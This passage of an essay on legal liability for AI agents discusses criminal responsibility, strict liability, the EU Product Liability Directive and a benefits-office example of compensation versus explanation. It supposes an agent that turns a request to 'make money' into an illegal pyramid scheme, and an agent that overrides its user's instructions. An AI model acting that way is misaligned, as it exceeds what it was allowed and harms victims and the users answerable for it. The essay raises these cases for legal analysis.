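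Suppose a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run the meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the people at the meetings may not know what they are part of. The agent planned everything, but the law does not recognise it as having a mind. There may therefore be nobody to hold responsible for the scheme, whereas Saunders could be held responsible for the poisoning.

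Krook works through five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and hired workers. Of the 20 combinations of party and scenario, only one involves clear guilt, when a user deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because the agent could never be guilty and most people connected with an ordinary crime are innocent too. Still, in one of the scenarios, a pyramid scheme, many people could be victims without anyone being guilty of a crime.

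Stated reasons might matter more in criminal cases than in civil ones, because prosecutors need to know what people intended. Krook imagines an agent telling a hired worker that its user asked for one thing but that the agent decided to do another. That message could help to clear the user. But a guilty user could have told the agent to write it, so investigators would do better to start with the user's instructions.

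One remedy is to convict people without proof of a guilty mind. Krook suggests this strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge, and for developers where the public suffers serious harm. It would deter some carelessness, but it would also convict people who meant no harm, which is much harder to defend than making them pay for damage.

Compensation would not close Danaher's "retribution gap", the lack of a fitting person to punish. The victims of the pyramid scheme might get all their money back and still want somebody convicted. The punishment may then fall on whoever is easiest to find. Krook warns that if the user is anonymous, the police may have a strong incentive to pursue the hired workers, the only people they can identify. Unlike Uber's safety operator, who had been watching a phone, a worker who innocently booked a meeting room has done nothing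 wrong.

### What liability without fault buys

When a company must pay for harm regardless of fault, victims have less to prove, and the cost falls on a party that profits from the system. The company also has a reason to take precautions that a court might not think of.

Suppose mix-ups between people with the same name cost claimants £20,000 a year, and an identity check would cost the software company £5,000 a year and prevent 90% of them. If the company had to pay for every mix-up, the check would save it £18,000 a year in compensation, so it would add the check without anyone telling it to. Under negligence law, it would pay only if claimants could prove that leaving out the check was careless.

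This works only if victims make claims. Few people would sue over a £40 charge for late rent. If a tenth of them did, the check would save the company £1,800, which is less than the £5,000 it costs. Small harms to many people therefore need some other remedy, such as a group claim or automatic repayment.

Liability without fault may also discourage useful systems. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the Hangzhou court warned it could hold back innovation in China. The European Union expected its new directive to encourage innovation, because the rules would be clear to businesses. Both are predictions, and the effect probably depends on how the law treats whatever the AI replaces. Suppose caseworkers wrongly suspended 300 payments a year and the agent wrongly suspends only 100. If the office must pay for all the agent's mistakes but only for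 its caseworkers' careless ones, the agent could cost the office more in compensation while harming fewer people. Applying the same rule to the agent and the caseworkers would avoid this problem.

A company can also pay to avoid explaining what its AI did. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence, but the company may prefer that to revealing how its system works. If it settles out of court, it may reveal even less. Courts also have less reason to find out what went wrong when the victim doesn't have to prove it.

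### The suspended payment with only half a remedy

Suppose the benefits office restores the claimant's payment, refunds the late charge and adds £100 for her trouble, but never tells her why the agent suspended her. She can pay her rent, but the other woman's payroll record is still in her file, so the agent may suspend her again next month. She cannot warn anyone else with a common name. If an address flag prompted the suspension, neither she nor her neighbours will learn of it. The office might not learn the cause either, since paying an occasional £100 costs less than investigating.

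Now suppose the office doesn't compensate her but tells her fully and truthfully what happened: the address flag led the agent to search her file, the agent matched the payroll record by name alone, and nobody had built in a check of dates of birth. The office removes the record, resumes her payments and apologises. She still has to pay the late charge, and perhaps interest on whatever she borrowed to keep her home. But she can be fairly confident that it won't happen again for the same reason, and her neighbours have evidence they can use to challenge the flag. The office has lost almost nothing, so it has little financial reason to look for the next mistake before it happens.

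Most people with rent due in six days would choose the money over an explanation, and they would be right to. The explanation does more for the next claimant, who has no say in the choice.

In an EU country, she would probably find it easier to get an explanation than compensation. She has a right to the actual reasons for an automated decision, but the Product Liability Directive does not cover a late charge, and the proposed directive that might have helped her sue over the office's fault will not become law unless the Commission revives it. Moffatt's argument would not help her, because he lost money by believing a chatbot and she never believed the letter. She could claim compensation under the GDPR if the office broke that law, for instance by keeping another woman's earnings in her file, or under any national law that lets people recover losses from a public body. In either case, she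 would need the explanation to show what the office did wrong.
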